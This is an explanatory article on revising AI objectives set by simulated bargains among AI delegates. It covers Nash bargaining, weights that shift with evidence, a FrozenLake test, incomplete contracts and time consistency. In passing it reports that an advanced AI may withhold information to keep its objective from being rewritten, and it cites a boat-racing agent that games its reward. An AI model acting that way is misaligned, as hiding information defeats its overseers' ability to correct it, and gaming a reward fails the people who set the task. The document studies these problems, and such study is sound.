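# Renegotiating objectives set by a simulated bargain when preferences change

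## What a simulated bargain fixes and why it goes out of date

A simulated bargain is a negotiation among AI agents whose result becomes the objective of an AI system. Each agent, called a delegate, represents the preferences of one person or group, called its principal. The idea belongs to AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems pursue what people want from them, and it addresses the problem that people want different things. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) points out that if "human values" means what all individuals want, there are practically none, and concludes that alignment has to be a negotiation among many principals whose values may conflict.

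Billions of people cannot negotiate with one another directly, so the bargain is simulated instead. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025) describes one such method, virtual bargaining, in which a system models what every affected party would bring to the bargain and can then let the models negotiate. The same paper argues that bargaining among actual humans becomes crucial in new situations that involve many parties and need a definitive agreement. Setting the objective of a powerful AI system fits that description fairly well, so people may have good reason to correct a simulated result later.

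They may also want to correct it because a bargain reflects the preferences and the balance of power on the day the delegates strike it, and both change. The obvious remedy is renegotiation, which replaces the terms of a standing agreement with those of a new bargain. An agreement's revision procedure sets out who may change it, when, and from what starting point. An agreement without one risks value lock-in, in which one set of values continues to govern later decisions and is very hard to change. Nobody has built a system whose objectives are set by a simulated bargain, so the evidence on how to revise one comes from theorems, thought experiments, human treaties and constitutions, and early tests of AI negotiators.

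### One AI for each person

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written a good deal on decision theory, put forward a simple version of the proposal in an online comment in January 2010. He started from the standard utilitarian method for serving a group, which is to average the members' utility functions. A utility function scores how good each outcome is for one person. But two people's scores have no common unit. Averaging Ann's and Ben's scores requires knowing how many of her points equal one of his, and this can't be worked out from the scores themselves.

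In Dai's scheme, the designers create N AIs for a group of N people and give each AI one person's utility function. They set a future date on which one AI, chosen at random, will be allowed to take over the universe. Until then, the AIs negotiate with each other under a supervising process, and the designers help them enforce their agreements where necessary.

Dai expected the result of the draw never to matter. The draw defines the fallback outcome, which is what each party gets if the delegates reach no agreement (bargaining theory calls this the disagreement point). Each person's fallback is one chance in N of a world shaped entirely by their own values, and otherwise a world shaped by somebody else's. Nearly everyone should be able to do better than that gamble by compromising. If every delegate joins the compromise, whichever AI wins the draw carries out the same plan. But once the winner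 holds all the power, it would often do better for its own principal by dropping the deal, so the scheme needs commitment, a means of making a party keep an agreement that it would later prefer to break.

Two better-known proposals resemble Dai's. Under coherent extrapolated volition, as Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* explains it, an AI would do what existing people would mostly agree on wanting if they knew more and reasoned better. Dai's delegates instead bargain from the preferences people have now, and can settle matters on which people would still disagree however much they reflected. The moral parliament also uses delegates, but they represent moral theories that one person finds plausible rather than different people.

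Dai claimed two advantages for his scheme. AI systems will need to know how to negotiate anyway, so designers would not have to add that ability specially, and an equal chance in the draw gives everyone equal bargaining power. One critic doubted that people who hold power now would ever accept equal odds. Dai replied that the method of bargaining and the distribution of bargaining power are largely separate matters, and that designers could use another distribution if equality proved impractical or wrong. A harder objection was that equal odds need not mean equal leverage. A delegate might threaten to do something dreadful unless the others gave way, and principals whose values make them easy to hurt would then lose out. Dai suggested setting a floor under each delegate's utility function at the value of the fallback, so that a threatened catastrophe counts as no worse than the draw and the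 threat no longer works. But a delegate built like that has no reason to avoid outcomes far worse than the fallback, whatever causes them.

The draw has a more serious flaw, which a note added to Arbital in 2023 credits to Thomas Cederborg. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed coherent extrapolated volition, signed the note and agrees with him. Suppose that one person in a hundred, if picked, would create a hell for everybody else, and would sincerely prefer to. Suppose also that this hell is a hundred times as bad as a good future is good. An ordinary person then has a 99% chance of a future worth at most +1 and a 1% chance of a future worth −100, for an expected value of at most −0.01, slightly worse than nothing. The delegates of the one per cent can ask for the whole future in exchange for doing no harm, and the others do no better by refusing. Dai's floor doesn't help, because the fallback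 already includes the harm. The argument uses invented numbers and assumes that the worst futures are much worse than good futures are good. But it otherwise requires only a few people with hostile wishes, and it counts heavily against the draw as a starting point.

People may also be dishonest about their preferences. Someone whose ideal amount of a good is 6 units could have their delegate ask for 12, then accept 6 in exchange for concessions elsewhere. Even if their minds could be read perfectly, people could still alter their own preferences for the same purpose.

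### The Nash bargaining solution

Dai's comment left open which agreement the delegates would reach. The most common answer in bargaining theory is the Nash bargaining solution, named after the mathematician John Nash: the feasible outcome that maximizes the product of the parties' gains over the fallback outcome. If *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on are the parties' utilities under an agreement, and *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on are their utilities at the fallback, the solution is the agreement with the largest value of

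(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂) × … × (*u*ₙ − *d*ₙ).

Choosing the agreement with the highest product of scores avoids the need for an exchange rate between them. If all of Ann's scores are multiplied by ten, every product grows tenfold, so the same agreement still comes out on top. Participants in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty*, an online attempt to work out the moral parliament collectively, favoured the Nash solution partly for this reason.

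In a small example, Ann and Ben must divide control of two decision domains. Ann values control of domain 1 at 3 and of domain 2 at 1, while Ben values them at 1 and 3. They can share control of a domain in any proportion, and the value of a share is proportional to its size. If they fail to agree, each gets 0.

| Division | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann takes both domains | 4 | 0 | 0 |
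| Each takes half of both | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Ann takes domain 1 and half of domain 2 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 5.25 |
| Ann takes domain 1, Ben takes domain 2 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

No other division has a product above 9, so the Nash solution gives Ann domain 1 and Ben domain 2, which is worth 3 to each. The solution would be the same if the fallback were Dai's random draw, which would give each of them an even chance of 4 or 0, worth 2 on average.

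The delegates can give this result to an AI system as a division of control or as a set of weights, where a weight is how much one principal's utility counts in the agreed objective. With weights, the system maximizes Ann's weight times Ann's utility plus Ben's weight times Ben's utility. Equal weights reproduce the bargain, because domain 1 adds 3 to the total in Ann's hands and 1 in Ben's, while domain 2 adds 1 in Ann's hands and 3 in Ben's. Ann would get domain 2 as well only if her weight were more than three times his. Whenever the parties can share or mix outcomes freely, as Ann and Ben can, the Nash solution maximizes the weighted total if each principal's weight is inversely proportional to that principal's gain.

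Equal weights are still a choice. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* calls weighting everyone's welfare equally a reasonable default and allows other settings that suit the system's function. A designer can also give some principals more influence in the bargain by raising their gains to a higher power in the Nash product. In the example, Ben would keep all of domain 2 until Ann's exponent was more than three times his.

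### What can change afterwards

The division of 3 and 3 fixes four things, any of which can change: what the delegates believed about the two domains, what Ann and Ben cared about, what each could have had without the other, and that there were two of them.

The simplest reason a bargain goes out of date is new information. If domain 2 turns out to be worthless to everyone, Ann still has her 3 and Ben now has 0. A fresh bargain over domain 1 alone would have given Ben half of it.

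Some changes in values give both parties a reason to renegotiate, and others give only one party a reason. If Ann and Ben swap values, the old division gives each of them 1, but they could both get back to 3 by swapping their shares, so neither has a reason to object to reopening the bargain. If only Ann changes, so that she also values domain 1 at 1 and domain 2 at 3, the old division gives her 1 and Ben 3, while a new Nash bargain would give them 2 each. Ann then wants to reopen the bargain, Ben has good reason to refuse, and the original bargain includes no rule for deciding whose wish should prevail. Most of the hard cases for a revision procedure are of this second kind.

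Power affects a bargain through each party's fallback. If Ann becomes able to get 3 without Ben's consent, the agreement still gives her 3, but she no longer gains anything from it. She will keep to it only if something compels her to or Ben offers better terms.

The last thing that can change is the list of parties. A child born after the bargain had no delegate, and neither did a group that formed later. The definition of coherent extrapolated volition has a similar cut-off, since it refers to humans who exist at the time. According to Arbital, though, it should also count if our descendants would predictably want something else a million years from now.

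Arbital's discussion argues against both fixing the objective permanently and letting it follow whatever people come to want. It gives the example of ancient Greeks instructing a superintelligent machine to seek glorious deaths in battle, and infers that any inflexible list of goals drawn up today would be about as foolish. But it also warns that change is not in itself an improvement. People left to themselves for a thousand years might wreck their own minds while trying to modify them, and a system that simply adopted their values at the end would adopt the results of that damage.

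### One bargain or many

Philosophers first met the problem of time in the moral parliament, a model Nick Bostrom suggested in 2006 as a way for a single person to act while unsure which moral theory is true. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) gives the fullest statement of it. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it, meaning their degree of belief from 0 to 1. The delegates trade votes and look for compromises before they vote. Under the voting rule that Newberry and Ord tentatively prefer, each option wins with a probability equal to its share of the votes, so even a small faction has something to bargain with. In Bostrom's example, a person 90 per cent confident in egoism and 10 per cent in utilitarianism would live mostly for themselves and perhaps give part of their income to reducing the risk of human extinction.

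A shift in credence changes who is represented in this parliament and how much influence they have, roughly as a shift in values or membership does in a simulated bargain. Newberry and Ord mostly set the matter aside by taking the options and credences as given, as if the parliament came into being mid-session whenever a decision arose. This lets them avoid asking when to hold new elections.

In 2014 Wei Dai published a post on deals that such delegates might strike across different possible futures, and a reader replied by describing the general difficulty as a dilemma. If the parliament decides only the next action, or the next short period, and then reconvenes with fresh votes, it misses swaps across time that every delegate would welcome. If it decides once on a policy for every future choice, the method becomes even harder to apply, and it is unclear how it could take in anything the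 person later learns about ethics.

Ann and Ben can illustrate the first horn of the dilemma if the two domains become two years. Ann values control at 3 in year 1 and 1 in year 2, and Ben the reverse. They bargain separately each year, with a fallback of 0. If Ann gets a share *a* of control in year 1, she gains 3*a* and Ben gains 1 − *a*. The product of their gains, 3*a*(1 − *a*), is largest when *a* is one half, so they split control equally, which gives Ann 1.5 and Ben 0.5. In year 2 these gains are reversed, so each ends up with a total of 2. A single bargain over both years would have given Ann the first year and Ben the second, for a gain of 3 each, so bargaining yearly leaves each of them with a third less.

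The score of 3 in Ann's column did not help her in year 1, because the Nash product ignores the scale of each person's scores, a feature that also made it attractive. Within a single issue that looks indivisible, it therefore cannot reflect that Ann cares more than Ben does. Her stronger preference counts only when she trades, giving up something she minds less about. Dai's random draw, repeated each year, would already be worth 1.5 to Ann and 0.5 to Ben in year 1. The yearly bargain gives them exactly the same, so negotiating would have achieved nothing.

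*Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* describes similar problems with the parliament. Suppose there is only one decision to make, and that on one theory option A is vastly worse than option B, while on another, slightly more probable theory A is slightly better. The delegates have nothing to trade, so the parliament picks A. In another case, the parliament's choices are inconsistent. Three equally credible theories rank three options A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. A parliament that meets only when a pair of options comes up will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A. One remedy it discusses is to have the delegates negotiate before they know which decisions will arise, which amounts to a wider bargain.

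The wide bargain has strong arguments in its favour, at least in theory, but it requires both commitment and foresight. The swap between Ann and Ben works only if Ann hands over year 2 when it comes, by which time she has already had the year she cared about. The delegates must also work out in advance what to do in circumstances that nobody has met yet. The 2014 reply suggested that they might bargain over policies with a branch for every way the credences could change, each weighted by its probability, but conceded that this was even messier. Ten yes-or-no questions about the future already produce 1,024 combinations of answers, and thirty produce more than a billion. The reply tentatively guessed, without proof, that one wide bargain is still the better of the two options.

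Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, discuss a closely related dilemma under the name "the problem of small worlds". They drop the voting, keep the bargaining and apply a version of the Nash solution. They find that its recommendation can depend on whether the theories bargain over one decision at a time or over a whole life of decisions together. Ann and Ben's two years are an example. The larger bargain allows more compromise but is impractical, and its result may depend heavily on the probabilities that the delegates initially assign to decisions they might face. The bargaining model behaves in many of the ways its supporters had hoped, but so does a rival method that averages the theories' verdicts after putting them on a common scale, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt do not claim that bargaining is better in general.

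In *Does any thorough discussion of moral parliaments exist?*, richard_ngo (2019) asked an online forum for serious treatments of the subject. Dai replied that the question in his 2014 post seemed to him a central open problem for the model, and that philosophers had done very little work on it. Some have since built new bargaining models. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use one to defend dividing resources among moral theories in proportion to credence, which they say already guides billions of dollars of philanthropy. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, comes closer to the problem of change over time by letting moral theories trade and make contracts about the future, and by treating changes of credence as a separate topic.

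## Writing terms that adjust without a new bargain

The first agreement can provide for some changes in advance, so that Ann and Ben don't have to renegotiate when they happen. The obvious way is to include contingent terms, which set out what happens if a stated event occurs. Weights also let an agreement adjust, though less visibly, because a system that maximizes a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities will change its plans as it learns more about the world, even if the weights stay fixed.

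### Fixed weights

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem that seems to support using fixed weights. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, restates it for AI agents. Suppose the AI and each of its principals rank gambles by expected utility, and the AI is indifferent between two gambles whenever all the principals are. Then the AI's utility function must be a weighted sum of theirs, plus a constant, with the same weights in every situation.

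This matters for any Pareto-optimal agreement, meaning one where no alternative would make one principal better off without making another worse off. If Ann and Ben share the same beliefs about what will happen, a Pareto-optimal AI maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities. This result does not determine the weights. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, an online post about coherent extrapolated volition, suggests agreeing on a common scale for everybody's utility functions and then adding them up. The Nash solution gives weights without a common scale.

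Fixed weights work well when new information is about how to achieve a goal. If one way of running domain 2 for Ben doesn't work, the system tries another. But fixed weights don't protect anyone's gain. Suppose Ann and Ben both knew from the start that domain 2 had a one in ten chance of turning out worthless. They could have agreed that Ben would then get half of domain 1, but the Nash solution for the whole gamble includes no such term. Ann keeps domain 1 either way, because control there is worth three times as much to her as to him, and Ben accepts an expected gain of 2.7. If domain 2 does turn out worthless, Ben is left with nothing and may want to reopen the agreement, even though both of them knew this could happen when they made it.

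### Weights that follow the evidence

Fixed weights are not enough when the principals make different predictions. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) shows this with a robot that must divide a cake between its two owners. Each owner values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. One is 90 per cent sure that the cake will be red, the other is 90 per cent sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each owner gets 20. If it gives the whole cake to the first owner when it is red and to the second when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30, or 27, so both prefer that policy.

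No fixed weights produce it. With roughly equal weights, the robot halves the cake whatever its colour, because two halves score 40 together and a whole cake scores 30. If one owner's weight is more than twice the other's, the robot gives that owner the whole cake, whatever its colour. At exactly two to one, the two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but one owner would still expect a score of no more than 20.

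Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, derived the rule that a Pareto-optimal policy has to follow instead. Call Ann principal 1 and Ben principal 2, with starting weights *w*₁ and *w*₂. After a series of observations *o*, the system chooses the action *a* with the largest value of

*w*₁ × *P*₁(*o*) × *E*₁(*u*₁ | *o*, *a*) + *w*₂ × *P*₂(*o*) × *E*₂(*u*₂ | *o*, *a*).

*P*₁(*o*) is the probability Ann's original beliefs gave to those observations, given the system's earlier actions. *E*₁(*u*₁ | *o*, *a*) is the utility Ann would expect, by her own beliefs, if the system took action *a* and then kept following the same rule. Ben's terms are defined the same way. Each choice depends on the later ones, so the rule is recursive, and the system solves it backwards from the last decision.

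The probabilities appear in the expression because Ann and Ben judge the whole plan before anything has happened. At that point, Ann's expected utility is a sum over the things the system might observe, where each entry is the probability she gives to an observation multiplied by the utility she expects after it. Ben's expected utility has the same form, with his probabilities. Since the plan can name a different action for each observation, the best plan maximizes the weighted total one entry at a time, and the entry for *o* is the expression above. If Ann and Ben gave *o* the same probability, that probability would multiply both terms equally and not affect the choice, so the weights would be fixed, as in Harsanyi's result.

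Suppose Ann gives a cold winter a probability of 0.8, Ben gives it 0.2, and neither cares about the weather for its own sake. They start with equal weights, and the system will assign the two domains in spring. If the winter is cold, the system multiplies Ann's weight by 0.8 and Ben's by 0.2, then rescales the weights to add up to 1, which makes them 0.8 and 0.2. Ann's weight is now four times Ben's. Anything above three times gives her domain 2 as well as domain 1, so she gets 4 and he gets 0. A mild winter has the opposite result.

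Beforehand, both prefer this plan to the plain division, which gives each of them 3. Ann thinks she has an 80 per cent chance of 4, worth 3.2 to her, and Ben thinks the same of his own chances. They have in effect made a bet with control of the system as the stake. Critch stresses that this happens without anyone deciding to reward good forecasters. A policy is not Pareto-optimal while a bet that both would welcome is still available.

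If a second cold winter follows, and Ann and Ben had again given it probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the ratio of their weights becomes 16 to 1. After five such winters it is 1,024 to 1. A run of mild winters could reverse this, but if something happens that a principal gave a probability of zero, that principal's weight falls to zero and no later evidence can raise it. A rule meant to keep an agreement flexible can therefore cause value lock-in by itself.

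Weights also change when principals differ in patience. Pitis shows that if they discount the future at different rates, the system has to multiply each principal's weight by that principal's discount factor at every step. If a year's delay reduces the value of something by half for Ann and by a tenth for Ben, weights that start equal are in the ratio 0.5 to 0.9 after one year and 0.25 to 0.81 after two. Ben's weight is then more than three times Ann's, and from the third year on he controls both domains. Ann can predict this at the start, because the schedule follows from the two discount factors, but she may like it much less when the third year arrives.

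### A test on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, built a small agent that follows the shifting-weights rule. It moves around FrozenLake, a standard test grid where the agent can slip on the ice. The first principal wants the agent to reach goal 1 and believes that every move works as intended. The second wants it to reach goal 2 and believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of sending the agent to an unintended neighbouring square. The agent treats each principal's weight as the probability that the principal has described the world correctly, and updates the weights after each move.

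In the first run, every move succeeded, as the first principal believed it would. The agent started towards goal 2. By frame 9 it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. The first principal had given eight successes a probability of 1, and the second had given them 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 0.17, so the first principal's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. The first principal had considered failure impossible, so its weight fell to zero at once and the agent went to goal 2.

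Desai and colleagues also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point on the route by averaging 100 simulations run from that point under the loser's own beliefs. In the first run, the second principal's expected reward stayed high until frame 9 and then dropped sharply. In the second run, the first principal could see immediately that the agent would never reach goal 1. They warn that a party in this position may be tempted to end the cooperation.

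Ben is in the same position after a cold winter. He has 0, while the division without a bet gave him 3, and a new bargain over the same domains would give him 3 again. He needn't have been foolish to end up here, since by his own beliefs he had bad luck. Critch and Russell suggest that settling bets openly could make contracts more attractive to both sides, but only if both remain willing to uphold them once the bets are settled. The rule therefore depends on commitment, because it makes a new bargain unnecessary only if Ben can't insist on one.

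The experiment is a demonstration on a toy problem. The simulated principals had fixed beliefs and no way to leave the deal, so the experiment measured when a loser would become dissatisfied but not what the loser would then do. One conference reviewer of *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* asked for richer environments and a more significant application, and another doubted that people could or would state their beliefs precisely enough for the method to work.

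The rule doesn't always give principals a reason to report what they really believe. A third reviewer saw honest reporting as an advantage of the rule, since accurate predictions earn weight, but the winter example shows how lying can help. Suppose Ann gives a cold winter a probability of 0.5, Ben still gives it 0.2, and the starting weights stay equal. If Ann's delegate reports honestly, a cold winter puts the weights at 2.5 to 1, which isn't enough to move domain 2, and she gets 3 whatever the weather. If it reports 0.65, a cold winter puts them at 3.25 to 1, and she gets both domains, worth 4. A mild winter puts them at 0.35 to 0.8, which isn't enough for Ben to take domain 1, so she still gets 3. Critch lists honest reporting of beliefs and utilities among the problems still to solve.

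### Principals with poor information

The shifting-weights rule takes influence away from people whose beliefs lead to poor predictions. They may have been careless, but they may also have had little schooling, live under censorship or have a delegate that models them poorly, and what happens to them matters just as much in every case.

The usual defence of the bet, that both parties accepted it, would not have satisfied the philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (2015), he argues that agreement carries no moral weight when people agree for opposite reasons. He imagines a poor country that could build a bridge to a rich and fast-growing neighbour. Some inhabitants want the bridge because they expect it to end their old way of life. The rest value that way of life, and want the bridge because they expect it to make things slightly more convenient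 without changing how they live. Mongin holds that an outside funder shouldn't treat this unanimity as a reason for or against building the bridge.

Ann and Ben's bet fits his description closely, since they want different outcomes and accept the same plan only because they expect different weather. Judged by results alone, the bet is bad whatever the weather, because it leaves one of them with 4 and the other with 0 when each could have had 3. Pitis makes a related criticism of the bargain in Desai and colleagues' paper, which he calls socially suboptimal when the AI knows more than its principals. If the system can already tell that the winter will be cold, Ben's delegate is giving up domain 2 and getting nothing in return.

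Mongin distinguishes between what people prefer and what they decide, and he accepts that a joint decision can be legitimate because the people concerned made it. This helps the defence if Ann and Ben negotiated in person, but much less in a simulated bargain, where their delegates placed the bet and they may never have heard of it.

One remedy is for the delegates to share what they know before they bet. Critch's theorem assumes something close to this, namely that each party knows what the other believes, has had the chance to learn from it, and still disagrees. He considers this unrealistic when one party has seen things the other hasn't, and suggests that a party might give up some weight in exchange for information.

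The delegates would have to exchange evidence, or at least keep revising their estimates in light of each other's, because comparing conclusions once can mislead. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn with many black balls and very few white ones, and neither sees the other's draw. Both draw white, so each thinks the other probably drew black and the number of white balls drawn is probably odd. An observer who hears both opinions can work out that both drew white, so the number is two and their shared opinion is wrong.

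If the delegates still disagree afterwards, the designer can evaluate everyone's prospects with one set of probabilities, presumably the AI's own. The weights then stay fixed, and nobody loses influence for being wrong. A milder option is to set a minimum for each weight. A minimum of 0.3 would keep the ratio in the winter example below three to one, so Ben would keep domain 2 whatever the weather.

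Either remedy makes the deal look worse to principals who trust their own forecasts. The owners of the cake would each expect 20 from an equal split instead of 27. Critch cares about this because he wants rival nations to prefer sharing an AI to racing to build separate ones. If two governments might walk away, including a few bets could be reasonable to get them to sign. One of the 2018 reviewers doubted even that, because people often prefer a fair deal to a Pareto-optimal one that favours somebody else. For billions of people who never see the bargaining, a single set of probabilities seems easier to defend.

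### A term for changed values

These mechanisms change the weights in response to evidence about the world, but the utility functions *u*₁ and *u*₂ stay as they were on the day of the bargain. If Ben comes to care more about domain 1 than domain 2, the system will keep serving his old preference for domain 2, perhaps with more weight than before if his forecasts were good. Critch mentions learning the principals' utility functions by watching them as a necessary extension, but this would not solve the problem by itself. If the system assumes that Ben's preferences never change, it will treat a change of mind as evidence that its earlier estimate was wrong.

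Ann and Ben could try to cover the case with a contingent term: "If Ben's priorities reverse, then Ann and Ben share control of both domains equally." After a reversal, Ben would value the two domains just as Ann does, and the term would give each of them a gain of 2, the same as a new Nash bargain would.

Their delegates might never write this term. Ben currently values half of each domain at 2 and all of domain 2 at 3, so the term would make him worse off by his present values. Ann would be worse off by hers too. A delegate instructed to pursue what its principal wants today will ask for the term only if its instructions also give some weight to what its principal may want later.

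Whoever writes the term also has to anticipate the right change. Suppose Ben's preferences shift only slightly, so that he values domain 1 at 2.1 and domain 2 at 1.9. His priorities have literally reversed, and equal shares under the term would give each of them 2. A new Nash bargain would leave Ann with about 95 per cent of domain 1 and give Ben the rest of it along with domain 2, which would be worth about 2.86 to her and 2 to him. The term therefore leaves Ann about 0.86 worse off than a new bargain would, and Ben no better off.

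A formula avoids that kind of waste. The agreement could require the system to recalculate the Nash solution whenever somebody's utilities change. This covers every change in how Ann and Ben value the two domains, including changes nobody thought of. But it also rewards lying. If Ben's values haven't changed but he claims to value domain 1 at 2.9 and domain 2 at 1.1, the recalculation gives him all of domain 2 and about 31 per cent of domain 1. By his real values that is worth 3.31, up from 3, while Ann falls from 3 to about 2.07. Under the cruder term, a false claim would have reduced his payoff from 3 to 2.

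Someone therefore has to check whether Ben has really changed. Under the cruder term, Ann has a reason to deny a real change, and under the formula, Ben has a reason to invent one. A verifier could look at what he says, what he chooses and how he spends his time, but he can alter any of these if he knows how they will affect the terms. The AI isn't a neutral source of evidence either. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) points out that an advanced system that expects people to rewrite its objective may withhold information to preserve its current one.

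### Why gaps remain

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield compare an AI's reward function, the rule that scores its behaviour, with a contract between an employer and a worker. Ideally both would be complete, specifying the right reward for every action in every situation. Economists and lawyers have long known that real contracts are never complete. A contract to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 looks complete, but the parties probably didn't mean it to apply if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

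Some gaps appear because nobody thought of the case, and others because working it out and writing it down would take too much effort. Gaps also appear because a court or other enforcer may be unable to verify that an event happened, even when the parties know it did. Reward functions have similar gaps. OpenAI once trained a system on a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points, and it learned to collect them by going round in circles and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that errors of this kind are routine and largely unavoidable. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) extends the argument to language models and says it is fundamentally impossible to specify completely the behaviour people want. Ben's change of values is hard to cover for all three reasons. The delegates may not foresee it, it could take too many forms to list, and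 an outsider can't easily confirm it.

A more detailed agreement can be worse than a sparse one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield cite work in economics on jobs that combine measurable and unmeasurable tasks. A school that pays teachers by their pupils' test scores gets more test preparation and less of the teaching that tests don't capture, so a fixed salary may work better. A term that reallocates control when survey answers shift could likewise change people's answers without changing what they want.

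Human contracts work despite their gaps because courts and customs fill them. A worker paid to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase that appears in the way, even if the contract never mentions vases, while a robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock it over. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that any robust solution to alignment will need AI systems that can draw on outside norms as the worker does. Terms that depend on norms would also help a bargain last, since the meaning of a term like "reasonable care" can change over the years without anyone redrafting it. But norms help most where people largely agree. Ann and Ben needed a bargain because they disagreed, and no custom determines who should have domain 1 once both want it.

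For such cases, the agreement can give someone the authority to decide, or deliberately leave a gap and have the parties renegotiate when they know more. Economists call the second option planned renegotiation, and it can be the better choice even when the parties could have written a term in advance. The gap matters even before anyone fills it, because the first contract sets the terms on which the parties bargain over the next one.

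## Deciding whether the agreement must be consistent over time

Planned renegotiation has a drawback if the parties can foresee it. In the earlier example of Ann and Ben dividing two years, a single bargain gives Ann year 1 and Ben year 2, worth 3 to each. If the delegates bargain again after Ann has had her year, only year 2 is left to divide, and they split it equally, as they would in yearly bargaining. Ann adds 0.5 to her 3 and Ben gets 1.5, so the totals become 3.5 and 1.5 instead of 3 and 3.

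Ben's delegate can predict this. If it expects a fresh bargain in year 2, it will refuse the swap and ask for half of year 1, because two equal splits are worth 2 to Ben. Ann then gets 2 as well. The right to reopen the agreement leaves her a full point worse off, so she would do better if she could give it up. She needs a way to commit herself, because her word alone gives Ben no reason to think she will hand over a year when she could have half of it.

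A person acting alone can face the same difficulty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes Gregory Kavka's puzzle, in which a billionaire offers a million dollars to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin causes a day of painful illness but no lasting harm. The money arrives in the morning, so by the afternoon there is no reason to drink, and anyone who understands this will struggle to form the intention. In Ann's case, year 1 corresponds to the million dollars, and handing over year 2 corresponds to drinking the toxin.

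An AI system that carries out the plan could provide the commitment, because nobody would bargain again in year 2. A revision procedure weakens that commitment. Whether this is a defect depends on what kind of consistency the agreement should have, and economists have often conflated three different requirements.

### Three demands

Suppose Ann and Ben's system can either hold a festival now that is worth 10 to each of them or wait a year and hold one worth 14 to each. The system might face this choice in three situations.

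| Situation | When the system decides | Smaller festival | Larger festival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near | Year 0 | 10 in year 0 | 14 in year 1 |
| Distant | Year 0 | 10 in year 5 | 14 in year 6 |
| Revisited | Year 5 | 10 in year 5 | 14 in year 6 |

Dynamic consistency requires the same choice in the distant and revisited situations. If the system plans in year 0 to wait for the larger festival, it must still choose to wait in year 5. Time invariance requires the same choice in the near and revisited situations, which both offer 10 at once or 14 a year later and differ only in calendar date. Stationarity requires the same choice in the near and distant situations. The system makes both of those choices in year 0, so stationarity does not determine whether anyone will later change the plan.

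Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, state the definitions for whole streams of outcomes. Let *c* and *c*′ be two possible futures, and let (*a*, *c*) be the future in which *a* happens and then *c*.

- Dynamic consistency, which they call time consistency: the system prefers (*a*, *c*) to (*a*, *c*′) now if and only if it will prefer *c* to *c*′ once *a* has happened.
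- Time invariance: it prefers *c* to *c*′ now if and only if it will prefer *c* to *c*′ once *a* has happened.
- Stationarity: it prefers (*a*, *c*) to (*a*, *c*′) now if and only if it prefers *c* to *c*′ now.

Any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy (2015) proved this for single dated payments in *Time Consistency*, and Millner and Heal observe that it holds in general. The table shows why. If the near choice matches both the distant choice and the revisited choice, those two must match each other.

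People can have one of these properties without the others. Halevy asked students to choose between a payment of $10 or $100 and a slightly different sum a week later, both when the earlier payment was due at once and when it was due about a month ahead. A month later, he had them choose again. More than half were consistent over time, but only three-quarters of those were also stationary. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in consistency over time and none in stationarity. A person can want wine on the tenth day but not on the ninth without ever changing their mind about it.

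Ann and Ben's yearly bargaining resembles a time-invariant system. Each year the delegates apply the same rule to whatever lies ahead and ignore who has already had what, which is why Ann can claim half of year 2.

### The theorem of Jackson and Yariv

The same problem can arise without a swap if principals differ in patience. Suppose the yearly discount factors are again 0.5 for Ann and 0.9 for Ben, and the system gives them equal weights. Seen from year 0, holding the festival in year 5 is worth 10 × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31 to Ann and 10 × 0.9⁵ ≈ 5.90 to Ben, for a total of 6.22. Holding it in year 6 is worth 0.22 to Ann and 7.44 to Ben, for a total of 7.66, so the system plans to wait until year 6.

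In year 5 the delegates apply equal weights again. The smaller festival is now worth 10 to each, a total of 20. The larger one is a year away, so it is worth 7 to Ann and 12.6 to Ben, a total of 19.6, and the system drops its plan. Ann has consistently preferred the earlier festival and Ben the later one, but in year 0 Ann's preference about year 5 counted for almost nothing because the date was so far off.

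The group shows what economists call present bias, like someone who always means to start saving next year. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, showed that this happens whenever a system adds up utilities with fixed weights and at least two people with nonzero weight have different discount factors, provided everyone gets the same enjoyment from the same outcome in a given year. They then asked whether another way of combining preferences could avoid it, and published the final version of their answer as *Collective dynamic choice* (2015).

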